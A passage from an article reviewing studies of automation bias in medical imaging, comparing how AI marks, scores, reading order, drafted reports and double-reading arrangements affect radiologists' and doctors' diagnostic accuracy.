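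On the 14 cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% when reading with AI. That is equivalent to recalling ten of the 14 women alone and five or six with AI.

The readers did better with the software on normal cases that it had falsely marked, so they did not follow it in everything. But in both groups of cases, they recalled fewer women with AI than without it. They may have taken both a missing mark and a low score as reassurance, or they may have become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round. If the second explanation is right, they should also have recalled fewer of the 26 women whose cancers the software had marked.

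The eye tracker recorded fixations, the moments when a reader's gaze rests on one spot.

| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | Fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Normal cases with false marks | Average length of a fixation | 0.56 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

According to AuntMinnie, fixations were shorter for the missed cancers. But according to the group's conference abstract and a passage from the *Radiology* paper quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026), they were shorter for the false-positive cases. Taib and colleagues interpret the first difference as reduced search effort and the second as a quicker, more superficial look at false marks. Correct AI output did not change how readers fixated.

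These differences are statistically significant but very small. Over 30 seconds, a reader with AI would make about one fewer fixation than a reader without it. That seems too small a difference to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they would have found alone. An average over the whole case could hide a larger change at the tumour, but readers may also have looked at it and dismissed it.

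All the readers read the cases without AI first, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of AI from the effect of a second reading. Practice or memory would normally improve performance, so the order is unlikely to have caused such a large fall in sensitivity. The sample was small, with 140 readings of missed cancers in each round. Hall lists other limitations that the researchers acknowledge: they tested one company's software, they had few normal cases without marks, and the readers had little experience of using AI.

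The study's results may not carry over to ordinary screening because its cases were unusual. The software missed 35% of the cancers in the set, far more than readers should normally encounter, and two-thirds of the women had cancer, compared with about 1% in screening. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets when targets are rare. A reader who expects almost every mammogram to be normal may need less reassurance to call one normal, so a missing mark could have a larger effect in practice than in the study. But cancers that the software leaves unmarked would also be much rarer.

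### Why another eye-tracking study found a benefit

In a Dutch experiment published in 2025, AI narrowed radiologists' search and improved their performance. *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) describes this experiment and a later one on wrong AI output. Twelve screening radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, first alone and then, at least seven weeks later, with an AI system called Transpara. They saw the system's risk category as soon as they opened a case and could click a button to see its marks.

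With AI, the area under the curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The radiologists' gaze covered less of the breast (9.5% of its area, down from 11.1%), but they spent longer looking at the tumours (5.4 seconds, up from 4.4). They spent less time on examinations in the lowest risk category (20 seconds, down from 25) and more on those of medium-high risk (47 seconds, up from 37). In an RSNA press release, Gommers suggests that low scores reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases.

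That reassurance was safe in this set of cases because the AI rated none of the cancers as low risk. The study therefore could not show what happens when a narrower search leaves out a tumour. Radiologists may have done slightly worse with AI on the few cancers it rated as intermediate risk. They recalled these in 22 of 48 readings without AI and 19 of 48 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

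Gommers also used eye tracking to divide missed cancers by cause. In a search error, the radiologist never fixated on the tumour. In a recognition error, the radiologist fixated on it for no more than a second. In a decision error, the radiologist looked for longer but still did not recall the woman for further tests.

| Type of error | Missed cancers without AI | Missed cancers with AI |
|---|---|---|
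| Search | 21 | 10 |
| Recognition | 50 | 24 |
| Decision | 94 | 81 |
| Total | 165 | 115 |

Search errors and recognition errors both fell by about half, although the changes in the proportions of each type were not statistically significant. Most of the remaining misses were tumours that the radiologist had looked at for more than a second. If omission errors follow the same pattern, telling readers to search the whole breast would prevent fewer than half of them.

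The later experiment directly tested how radiologists read cancers that the AI had missed. Nine Dutch radiologists read another 150 mammograms without AI and with two versions of the Transpara display, in random order. One version showed the marks immediately and the other showed them only on request. Gommers deliberately included 48 cases in which the AI was wrong, either because it had marked a normal mammogram or because it had left a cancer unmarked and labelled it as low suspicion.

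When the AI was right, showing its marks, either on request or immediately, raised the area under the curve from 0.90 to 0.97. When it was wrong, the area fell from 0.38 without AI to 0.23 with marks on request and 0.21 with marks shown immediately. An area below 0.5 means that the radiologists tended to rate the normal cases as more suspicious than the cancers. They did this even without AI, probably because the same features misled both them and the software.

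On the unmarked cancers alone, sensitivity was 27.2% without AI (22 of 81 readings), 19.8% with marks on request (16 of 81) and 12.3% with marks shown immediately (10 of 81). The readings covered only nine cancers, and the falls were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But their direction matches the Nottingham result, and the random order makes it less likely that the Nottingham readers did worse merely because AI came second.

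The size of the harm differs partly because the studies used different cancers. Reading alone, the Nottingham readers had found 71% of the cancers the AI missed, while the Dutch radiologists had found only 27%, so their detection rate had less room to fall.

For the AI to help overall, its benefit on the cancers it marks has to outweigh that harm. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers. If readers' sensitivity on those ten falls by 32 percentage points, as in Nottingham, they miss about three more cancers. To make up for this, the AI would have to raise their sensitivity on the other 90 by about 3.6 points. With the largest fall in the Dutch experiment, 15 points, it would have to raise it by about 1.7 points. An AI that misses few cancers can therefore help overall even if each miss badly misleads readers.

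An AI can also make readers recall fewer women overall. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish experiment with a high proportion of cancers, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28%, and cut average reading time from 21 to 13 seconds. The sensitivity result combines cancers that the AI found with those it missed, so it does not measure omission errors. But it shows that readers can miss more cancers when AI support helps them read faster and raise fewer false alarms.

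### Where to set the threshold for marking

A system that scores every area displays a mark where the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold leaves fewer cancers unmarked but produces marks for more healthy women. The following invented figures for 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, illustrate the trade-off.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers left unmarked | 20 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
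| Healthy women with a mark | 990 of 9,900 | 4,950 of 9,900 |
| Chance of cancer if there is a mark | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| Chance of cancer if there is no mark | 0.22% | 0.10% |

Lowering the threshold makes the AI mark 15 of the 20 cancers it had left unmarked. But as happened with CAD, it also makes each mark less informative and makes readers more reassured when there is no mark. They may then be even more likely to miss the five cancers that remain unmarked, and they may begin to ignore correct marks.

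Taib and colleagues recommend that manufacturers prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. They add that this should not increase the number of marks, which was associated with longer reading times. The median was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Changing the threshold cannot achieve both aims, because finding more cancers without adding marks requires a more accurate algorithm.

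The nine seconds matter in a large programme. Dutch screening radiologists each read almost 270 examinations on a typical day, according to Gommers, so a lower threshold that added nine seconds to 100 of these would lengthen the day by 15 minutes. However, the marks may not cause all of the delay, because software tends to mark images that are difficult anyway. In the first Dutch experiment, radiologists took about 12 seconds longer over medium-high-risk examinations than over low-risk ones even without AI. With AI the difference grew to 27 seconds, so the AI's output seemed to cause some of the delay.

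One alternative is to show the software's findings only where a reader asks for them. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* describes a workstation on which readers probe a location and see a malignancy rating if the software has found something there. This avoids cluttering the image with marks, but it cannot draw attention to a tumour the reader has overlooked, and she could still dismiss one she has noticed because the software shows no rating for it.

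Choosing a good threshold once may not be enough, because the rate of missed cancers can change. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna warns that radiologists who are used to a reliable system may not notice when an update to the AI or the mammography machine changes the AI's performance. A false mark is visible on the screen, but a cancer that both the software and the reader missed may not be found until the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. Clauser therefore recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own population.

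## Whether it matters if the AI is seen before or after the first judgement

In most experiments where AI output misled radiologists, they could see the output while still forming an opinion. A simple remedy is AI-second reading, in which radiologists record a judgement before seeing the output. Like blinding in double reading, this changes only when they receive the information.

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output should protect the radiologist, because she has no AI score to anchor on and, with no marks to guide her search, has to examine the whole image herself. The recorded judgement also lets a hospital count negative consultations. But this reading order cannot prevent every omission error. A radiologist who has found a tumour can still withdraw the finding when she learns that the software marked nothing there.

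Committing to a judgement before seeing the AI's output may also cause errors, because people anchor on their own estimates too. A radiologist who has just finished a case may ignore good advice because they don't want to reopen the case or admit a mistake. Committing first therefore improves decisions only if readers resist wrong advice more than right advice, so lower agreement with the AI is not an improvement in itself.

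### Veterinary radiologists who rarely changed their minds

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. The radiologists all examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight saw it only after making all 33 decisions for an image, and could then revise them.

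The AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60%. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the image earlier had reported it. They deliberately chose many images on which those radiologists disagreed.

AI-first readers agreed with the AI on 91% of findings and AI-second readers on 89%. The AI flagged 11% of findings, so most of this agreement was that a finding was absent. When the AI flagged a finding, AI-first readers reported it 71% of the time and AI-second readers 65%.

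The flags seem to have had an effect beyond that of the scores. AI-first readers reported 20% of the findings scored 55–59%, just too low for a flag, and 48% of those scored 60–65%. Some of that increase must reflect real differences between the findings, because AI-second readers, who made nearly all their decisions before seeing any flags, reported 25% and 40%. But the increase was 13 percentage points larger among AI-first readers.

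The AI-second readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions (0.7%), so the AI cannot have altered their accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. They revised about 5% of the decisions that conflicted with the AI's. In effect they were reading unaided, although the AI was correct on about 94% of findings, compared with about 90% for them and 91% for the AI-first readers.

Fogliato and colleagues then separated correct from incorrect advice. They used only the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least, because the majority verdict is most reliable for those findings.

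| | AI-first | AI-second |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Absent findings reported when the AI was right | 4% | 6% |
| Absent findings reported when the AI was wrong | 41% | 36% |
| Present findings missed when the AI was right | 11% | 8% |
| Present findings missed when the AI was wrong | 27% | 25% |

AI-first readers were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as one would expect if they gave it more weight. Committing to a judgement first made readers less likely to follow the AI, but no better at telling when it was right. However, the differences are small for groups of 11 and 8 people. AI-first readers also missed slightly more of the findings that were present even when the AI was right, which greater reliance on the AI cannot explain.

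Order made little difference for findings that need immediate treatment. When the AI flagged these findings, radiologists who saw its results first reported 67% of them, and those who saw its results second reported 65%. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results. One explanation they offer is that the radiologists put more effort into the critical findings and paid less attention to the flags.

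When AI-first readers reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% for AI-second readers. The difference is uncertain because there were so few readers, but it suggests that disagreeing with the AI prompted more doubt in readers who had not yet committed to a judgement. AI-first readers also found the AI useful for 36% of images, compared with 17% for AI-second readers.

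### Wrong mammogram categories, shown first or second

Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (2026), tested deliberately wrong AI advice shown before and after the radiologist's first judgement. This was the Milan experiment, in which radiologists followed wrong recommendations about a third of the time. Six breast radiologists, two each with low, medium and high experience, read 200 mammograms three times, first unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps of the areas that had most influenced the AI, with at least a month between rounds.

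The AI suggested a category similar to a BI-RADS category. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 60 of the suggestions (30%) by one category, which made them wrong but plausible. In each round with AI, the radiologists saw half of these 60 before deciding and half afterwards. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* gives the results.

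| | Wrong advice followed, AI alone | Wrong advice followed, AI with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| AI-second | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The researchers call the error automation bias when the radiologist sees the AI first, and "anchoring-related revision bias" when she sees it second. The second name is confusing, because the radiologist is giving up a correct first judgement. This is a negative consultation, which is nearly the opposite of anchoring on her own judgement.

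The least experienced pair followed wrong advice in 41.7% of AI-first cases and 38.3% of AI-second cases, while the most experienced pair did so in 30.0% and 28.3%. Each percentage is based on 60 readings by two people, so the gap between the pairs in AI-first reading is just seven readings. Even with heatmaps, the most experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in about one case in six.

Heatmaps appear to have halved the error rate whether the AI came first or second, but the study design exaggerates their effect. The radiologists saw heatmaps only in the last round, after they had read every mammogram twice and had a chance to learn that the AI was unreliable. The adjusted odds ratios, 0.56 for AI-first cases and 0.61 for AI-second cases, also imply that the error rate fell only from about a third to a quarter, a smaller improvement than the raw counts show.

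Testing heatmaps on artificial errors has another problem. If the heatmaps came from the AI's original output, they would still have reflected that output where the researchers had changed the category, and any mismatch could have alerted the radiologists. When an AI makes a real error, its heatmap comes from the same mistaken calculation, so there may be no mismatch to notice.

When the researchers had not changed the AI's suggestion, accuracy was 86.2% in the unaided round and 90.1% in the round with AI and heatmaps. Part of that gain may come from practice.

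### Why order made so little difference in Milan

The experiment was too small to show that order does not matter. The AI-first and AI-second rates without heatmaps differ by only four readings, but even if every reading were independent, the true difference could range from about 8 percentage points in favour of AI-first reading to 12 in favour of AI-second.

The two rates also seem to measure slightly different things, because the AI-first rate would include some readings that the radiologist would have miscategorised anyway, while the AI-second rate counts only correct first judgements that she changed. A like-for-like comparison might therefore even have favoured AI-first reading.

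The fixed sequence of rounds could also have hidden a difference. Every radiologist had judged every mammogram unaided before seeing any AI output, so an AI-first reader who vaguely remembered her earlier opinion was not really starting from the AI's suggestion. The same six radiologists also read in both orders, so habits formed in one could have carried over into the other.

Finally, moving a rating by one category is a small change. A radiologist who hesitated between two adjacent categories can accept the AI's choice without feeling that she has reversed her judgement. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, had to switch between yes and no after completing a list of 33 decisions. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the effort of reopening a finished case discouraged them from revising their answers.

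Other AI-second experiments confirm that people sometimes revise a first judgement. After committing to an answer, the British general practitioners moved well towards the risk calculator's figure, and the student radiographers became less accurate when given wrong feedback on bone X-rays. But the Romanian residents studied by Cîrlig and colleagues seldom changed their BI-RADS category. How firmly readers keep to a first judgement evidently depends on the task.

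### Doctors using language models

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared seeing the AI before and after a first judgement among 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. In an hour, each doctor worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and recommended next steps. The AI was a customised version of GPT-4 that gave its own analysis, compared it with the doctor's and criticised both.

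The 27 doctors in the AI-first group scored 85% on average. The 43 in the AI-second group scored 75% with conventional resources such as medical databases, and 82% after consulting the AI and revising their answers. The three-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance (95% CI −1.7 to 7.6). For the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16). Among the AI-second group's 146 cases, these decisions improved in 52 after the doctor saw the AI's output and worsened in 12.

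This is the best evidence that AI-second use can reduce the benefit of good advice. It provides little evidence on whether AI-second use protects against bad advice, because the researchers did not report separate results for cases in which the AI was wrong. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, well above the unaided doctors. When an AI is that much better than its users, almost anything that leads them to adopt more of its answers will raise their scores.

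The AI-second group also did not receive an independent second opinion. These doctors pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the answers influenced the model despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of AI-second cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. A doctor could easily mistake this overlap for confirmation. A hospital can avoid the problem by running the model on the case alone and hiding the result until the doctor has committed to an answer. An image classifier that receives only the scan does not have this problem.

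In another experiment, doctors agreed with the AI more when they saw its output after making their own diagnosis. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) used 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone, then again after reviewing the output of a language model that searches the medical literature. Three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

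Accuracy was similar, at 48–56% for doctors who committed to an answer before using the AI and 45–62% for those who had the AI from the start. But the correlation between a doctor's answers and the AI's was 0.72 to 0.88 for those who committed first and 0.29 to 0.75 for the others. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors who committed first used the AI to correct or confirm their answer, while those who had it from the start treated it as one more source of ideas.

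The comparison involves few people, and the two groups differed in seniority as well as in reading order. The difficulty of the cases may also explain why the result contradicts the veterinary experiment. Junior specialists working alone were right about only 35% of the cases, so they may have had little confidence in their first answers. The veterinary radiologists were right about most findings and had less reason to change their answers to match the AI's.

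*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* provides the clearest support for making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. Physicians in the study thought aloud while diagnosing cases. They received AI advice after making their own diagnosis, alongside the clinical information, or not at all. Those who received advice afterwards were the most accurate, and those who received none were the least. The physicians who made their own diagnosis before receiving advice also examined the clinical information more thoroughly, engaged more with the AI's reasoning and, unlike the veterinary radiologists, were better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

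That difference may arise because the physicians saw the AI's reasoning. A physician who has already worked through a case can check an argument against what she knows and see where it fails. The veterinary radiologists received only scores and flags, with no reasoning to check.

The best order may also depend on the difficulty of the case and on professional pride. *The Devil's Advocate* describes a randomised crossover experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists (specialists in rehabilitation medicine) diagnosed swallowing disorders from video. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output improved performance on cases of medium difficulty but could reduce it on difficult ones, where the physiatrists resisted advice that contradicted them. The researchers attribute this resistance to a threat to the physiatrists' identity as experts. Seeing the AI's output from the start reduced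 the resistance but risked automation bias in simpler cases. If this pattern holds elsewhere, committing first helps least in difficult cases, where clinicians most need a second opinion.

### Editing a report that the AI has drafted

A report drafted by AI is the most extreme form of AI-first reading, because the radiologist starts from a complete set of conclusions in wording she could sign. She can accept a sentence without effort, but to disagree with it she has to rewrite it. Omissions are harder to notice than false statements, because an omission gives her no statement to check against the image.

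Drafts save time. Northwestern Medicine, a hospital network in Chicago, introduced a system that drafts X-ray reports, and researchers compared about 12,000 readings with drafts to the same number without. *AI boosts radiologist productivity by 15% at Northwestern Medicine*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the average time per report fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds and that peer review found no difference in clinical accuracy. Physics World reports that some radiologists became as much as 40% more efficient. For CT, Carey's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* describes an efficiency gain of nearly a quarter across 52,230 studies.

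The finding about accuracy is reassuring, but peer review may not catch the errors that drafts introduce. If reviewers see the finished report, they may repeat an omission that has already passed from the draft to the radiologist. An average over thousands of X-rays could also hide harm in the minority of cases where the draft was wrong.

Drafts can also improve accuracy. In a Korean study, five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays with and without AI drafts. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* reports that drafts saved 14 seconds per image and raised sensitivity for some findings. Report format may matter too. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* describes research in which structured templates directed readers' attention to the image more than free text did, and adding AI to the templates improved diagnostic accuracy.

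In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) deliberately added errors to draft reports so that they could check whether radiologists corrected them. One qualified radiologist and two residents reported 20 chest CT scans, starting either from a standard template or from a simulated AI draft. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the drafts from the original reports and to add one to three errors to half of them.

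The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. An experienced radiologist then checked the final reports and found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with drafts and 0.38 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Reports based on drafts with planted errors were not significantly worse than those based on the template, but only about 15 reports started from such drafts, too few to rule out a considerable increase in errors. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company or had co-founded it.

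The standard template is also a kind of anchor, because it describes a completely normal chest and the radiologist changes whatever is wrong. A draft that omits a finding contains the same reassuring sentence as the template, so drafts may cause few additional omissions. Unlike the template, a draft can also contain false findings, but the researchers' software highlighted every abnormality in the draft, which prompted the readers to check them.

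Real AI drafts contain plenty of errors. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, cites a large study of chest X-rays in which evaluators judged that AI reports had missed a finding in 18.5% of assessments, compared with 17.8% for radiologists' reports. A draft this good can still improve the final report, but as with double reading, only if the radiologist does not come to miss the same findings as the AI.

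Many studies of drafts measure something other than accuracy. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists edited AI drafts of chest X-ray reports before a senior radiologist finalised them. When experts compared reports written with and without AI, at least three preferred the AI-assisted version in 52.7% of cases. But a clearer, more complete report can still repeat the draft's mistake.

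*NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes radiologists who could copy and edit AI reports on CT scans. Their self-reported time per scan fell from an average of 26 minutes to 13, and the researchers state that diagnostic accuracy needs separate evaluation. The radiologists seldom thought the AI had identified anything they had initially missed, and explained that they had already reviewed each case carefully. If radiologists skip that review to save more time, errors in the AI's draft will be more dangerous.

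### What committing first costs

Making a judgement before seeing the AI's does not necessarily take longer. The veterinary radiologists spent a median of 152 seconds per image when they saw the AI first and 139 when they saw it second, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, AI-second cases took an average of 688 seconds and AI-first cases 631, a difference that could also have been due to chance. When the researchers excluded six AI-second participants who had not followed the procedure, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, and became statistically significant.

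The larger drawback of requiring radiologists to read every case fully before seeing the AI's output is that AI saves them less time. They lose much of the benefit of drafts, and of low scores that speed up normal cases. A hospital could limit this loss by asking them to record a single category or a short list of findings, instead of a full report, before seeing the draft.

How AI-first reading affects accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. In the veterinary experiment's most reliable findings, AI-first readers were two percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and four points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, AI-first reading is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the AI is right 94% of the time, the advantage is about 1.6 points. These figures are imprecise, and they treat every error as equally serious. A hospital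 that worries most about a rare but dangerous error might reasonably accept lower average accuracy to avoid it.

Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output therefore makes most sense when readers are good at the task on their own, the AI's errors are serious, and readers can check its reasons and easily revise their answer. It makes less sense when the AI is far more accurate than the reader, or when readers treat their first answer as final. The order may also affect how jurors judge a radiologist who misses an abnormality, which could influence a hospital's choice regardless of the effect on accuracy.

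Fogliato and colleagues suggest choosing, for each finding, whether radiologists see the AI's output before or after their first judgement, according to the AI's confidence. They also propose keeping AI-first reading but asking radiologists to write down their reasons, or get a second opinion, when they disagree with a confident AI about a critical finding. This second proposal would preserve the speed of AI-first reading and might discourage radiologists from carelessly rejecting good advice. However, it would not stop them from carelessly accepting bad advice, and might encourage it, because agreeing would be less work.

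For screening mammography, the most important test would compare the two orders on cancers that the AI leaves unmarked, because an unaided search should help most with those. None of these experiments did that. The closest evidence comes from the Dutch experiment, where radiologists recalled slightly more of the unmarked cancers when they had to request the AI's marks than when the marks appeared immediately. But that difference could be due to chance, and radiologists could request the marks before they had finished searching.

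## Readings that combine a colleague's opinion with an AI output

The experiments on reading order involved one clinician and one AI system. Double reading adds a colleague, who may have seen the same AI output. If that output is wrong and both readers follow it, their agreement looks like two independent opinions but comes from a single mistake.

### Who sees what

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, describes three ways to add AI to double reading. AI can replace the second reader, decide which mammograms need one reader and which need two, or display its marks on the screen while both radiologists read. A fourth option is to hide the AI's output from both readers and reveal it only at arbitration.

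The table shows what happens under each arrangement to ten cancers that the AI misses. It assumes that a radiologist misses 29% of them when reading alone and 61% when she can see that the AI found nothing, as in the Nottingham experiment. It also assumes that two radiologists' misses are independent.

| Arrangement | Who can see the AI output | Cancers no reader recalls, out of 10 the AI misses |
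|---|---|---|
| AI replaces the second reader | Arbiters | 2.9 |
| AI output visible to both readers | Both readers and arbiters | 3.7 |
| AI assigns low-risk cases to one reader | That reader | 6.1 |
| AI output visible only at arbitration | Arbiters | 0.8 |

The figures for two radiologists are too low because real readers often miss the same cancers. The Nottingham cases were also unusual, and the table leaves out the cancers that the AI finds, which are the reason for using it. But the table does show that the harm from the same wrong output can vary greatly, depending on who sees it and how many people read the case afterwards.

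How a false alarm spreads depends on how the AI is used. When AI replaces the second reader, a false alarm normally causes a disagreement with the first reader, which goes to arbitration. When both radiologists can see the AI's marks, both may accept a false mark, and a case that both want to recall often skips arbitration. When AI decides which cases get a second reader, a high score adds one, but both readers may have seen that score. If the AI output is shown only at arbitration, the arbiters have to dismiss every false alarm themselves.

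A colleague's mistake can also go uncorrected. If the first reader overlooks a cancer and an independent AI flags it, the arbiters still have to choose between them. Hiding the AI's output protects the first readings, but the benefit depends on how arbiters treat a finding that only the AI flagged.

### An independent opinion or marks on the screen

Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025), in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, compared two of these arrangements using 150 mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. Twenty-six radiologists read them with and without a commercial AI system's output. The researchers simulated double reading by combining one radiologist's unaided decisions with either another radiologist's or the AI's.

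| Reading | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist alone | 69.2% | 91.8% |
| One radiologist with AI output in view | 84.5% | 90.8% |
| Two radiologists (simulated) | 87.4% | 84.0% |
| One radiologist and an independent AI (simulated) | 91.8% | 83.0% |

Combining a radiologist's decisions with the AI's independent decisions raised sensitivity by 22.6 percentage points, but showing the radiologist the AI's output raised it by only 15.3. Radiologists who saw the output therefore lost about a third of the possible gain. They must have rejected some correct marks, missed some cancers that the AI had not marked, or both.

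They also avoided many false alarms, since specificity was almost eight percentage points higher than with the independent AI. The simulation seems to have counted a recall by either reader as a recall by the pair, which favours sensitivity. Arbitration would have reduced both the extra cancers detected and the extra false alarms.

*Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* simulated several ways of combining AI with human readers, using Australian data, and found that automation bias improved results with a single reader but worsened them with several. Deferring to an accurate AI brings a single reader closer to its performance, but it makes two readers' judgments less independent of each other.

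### The same advice with a human or an AI label

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether clinicians resist wrong advice more when they believe it comes from a machine. The study included 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and diagnostic advice. The advice was accurate for six cases and inaccurate for two. All of it came from human experts, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

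Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but the other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly by label. The label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group, but radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other doctors about 38% better.

Radiologists said they thought less of the AI's advice but appeared to follow it about as much. The label may still matter, because the study could have missed a modest effect on accuracy. For the doctors who were not radiologists, the p-value was 0.08.

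Individuals differed widely. Among the radiologists, 28% gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was inaccurate, and another 28% gave the right one both times. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Two cases are too few to classify anyone as gullible or critical, and nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so it is unknown how many participants would have been wrong anyway.

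Other studies differ on whether clinicians give more weight to a colleague's advice or an algorithm's. In the trial on predicting imminent death, clinicians gave the algorithm's advice more weight. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found signs of the opposite in a simulated screening service.

Four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. For each case, the researchers randomly chose whether the first reader's marks came from an AI or from one of five other radiologists, and whether to reveal the source. All marks appeared as identical boxes. The second reader, whose decision was final, could accept, remove or add marks.

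The second readers corrected a first-reading error in 19.1% of readings when they knew that the marks came from the AI, and in 13.6% when they did not. Because readers were randomly assigned to know the source or not, this is fairly direct evidence that an AI label can make readers more critical.

A separate analysis compared first readings that were equally correct or incorrect and found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was the AI. This is weaker evidence about the effect of the source, because the AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise. For example, second readers corrected 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses.

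The extra scepticism led second readers to reject a correctly marked cancer in 13 readings, and in all 13 the AI had made the mark. Final sensitivity was 85.2% after an AI first reading and 90.7% after a human one, although the AI and the human first readers had been about equally sensitive. Each group had roughly 184 readings of cancers, so those 13 rejections are enough to account for the difference.

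Second readers were also better at removing false alarms (193 of 394 across both sources) than at finding missed cancers (20 of 52). A missed cancer, like an omission from a drafted report, leaves the next reader with no finding to check.

Gaube and colleagues measured whether physicians reached the right diagnosis when shown advice, while Sossavi and colleagues measured whether radiologists corrected a system's marks after reading about its weaknesses. The AI in the screening experiment also raised many more false alarms than the human readers, so the radiologists may have reacted to its poor specificity more than to the fact that it was an AI.

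### How panels treat cases that only the AI flagged

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, offers evidence from real screening. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's output, and any of the three could send the case to a consensus discussion. The trial included 54,991 women between April 2021 and June 2022. Combining one radiologist with the AI detected 4% more cancers than combining two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

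The article also reports what the panels did with 5,480 flagged cases. Multiplying the share recalled by the share of recalled women who had cancer gives the number of cancers found per 1,000 flagged cases.

| Who flagged the case | Recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22.0% | 10 |
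| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25.0% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

Panels were three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged by the AI alone, but they found half as many cancers per radiologist flag as per AI flag. When both radiologists flagged a woman and the AI did not, the panels recalled her more than half the time, and only one in 40 of the women recalled this way had cancer. Judging by these numbers, the panels trusted their colleagues too much, the AI too little, or both.

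The 22% figure alone does not show that the panels should have recalled many more of the AI's cases. The panels presumably chose the most suspicious ones, and the next most suspicious might have included far fewer cancers. The researchers also acknowledge that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. Cancers diagnosed later among the women the panels did not recall would show how much they missed, but the researchers were still waiting for those data.

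Two other studies allow a rough comparison. In the Scottish GEMINI study (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*), de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) revealed the AI's output only after routine double reading had ended without a recall. In a German study (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*), Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) hid the AI's output during the first two readings and revealed it at the consensus conference. The German figures come from subtracting the results of double reading from those of double reading plus AI.

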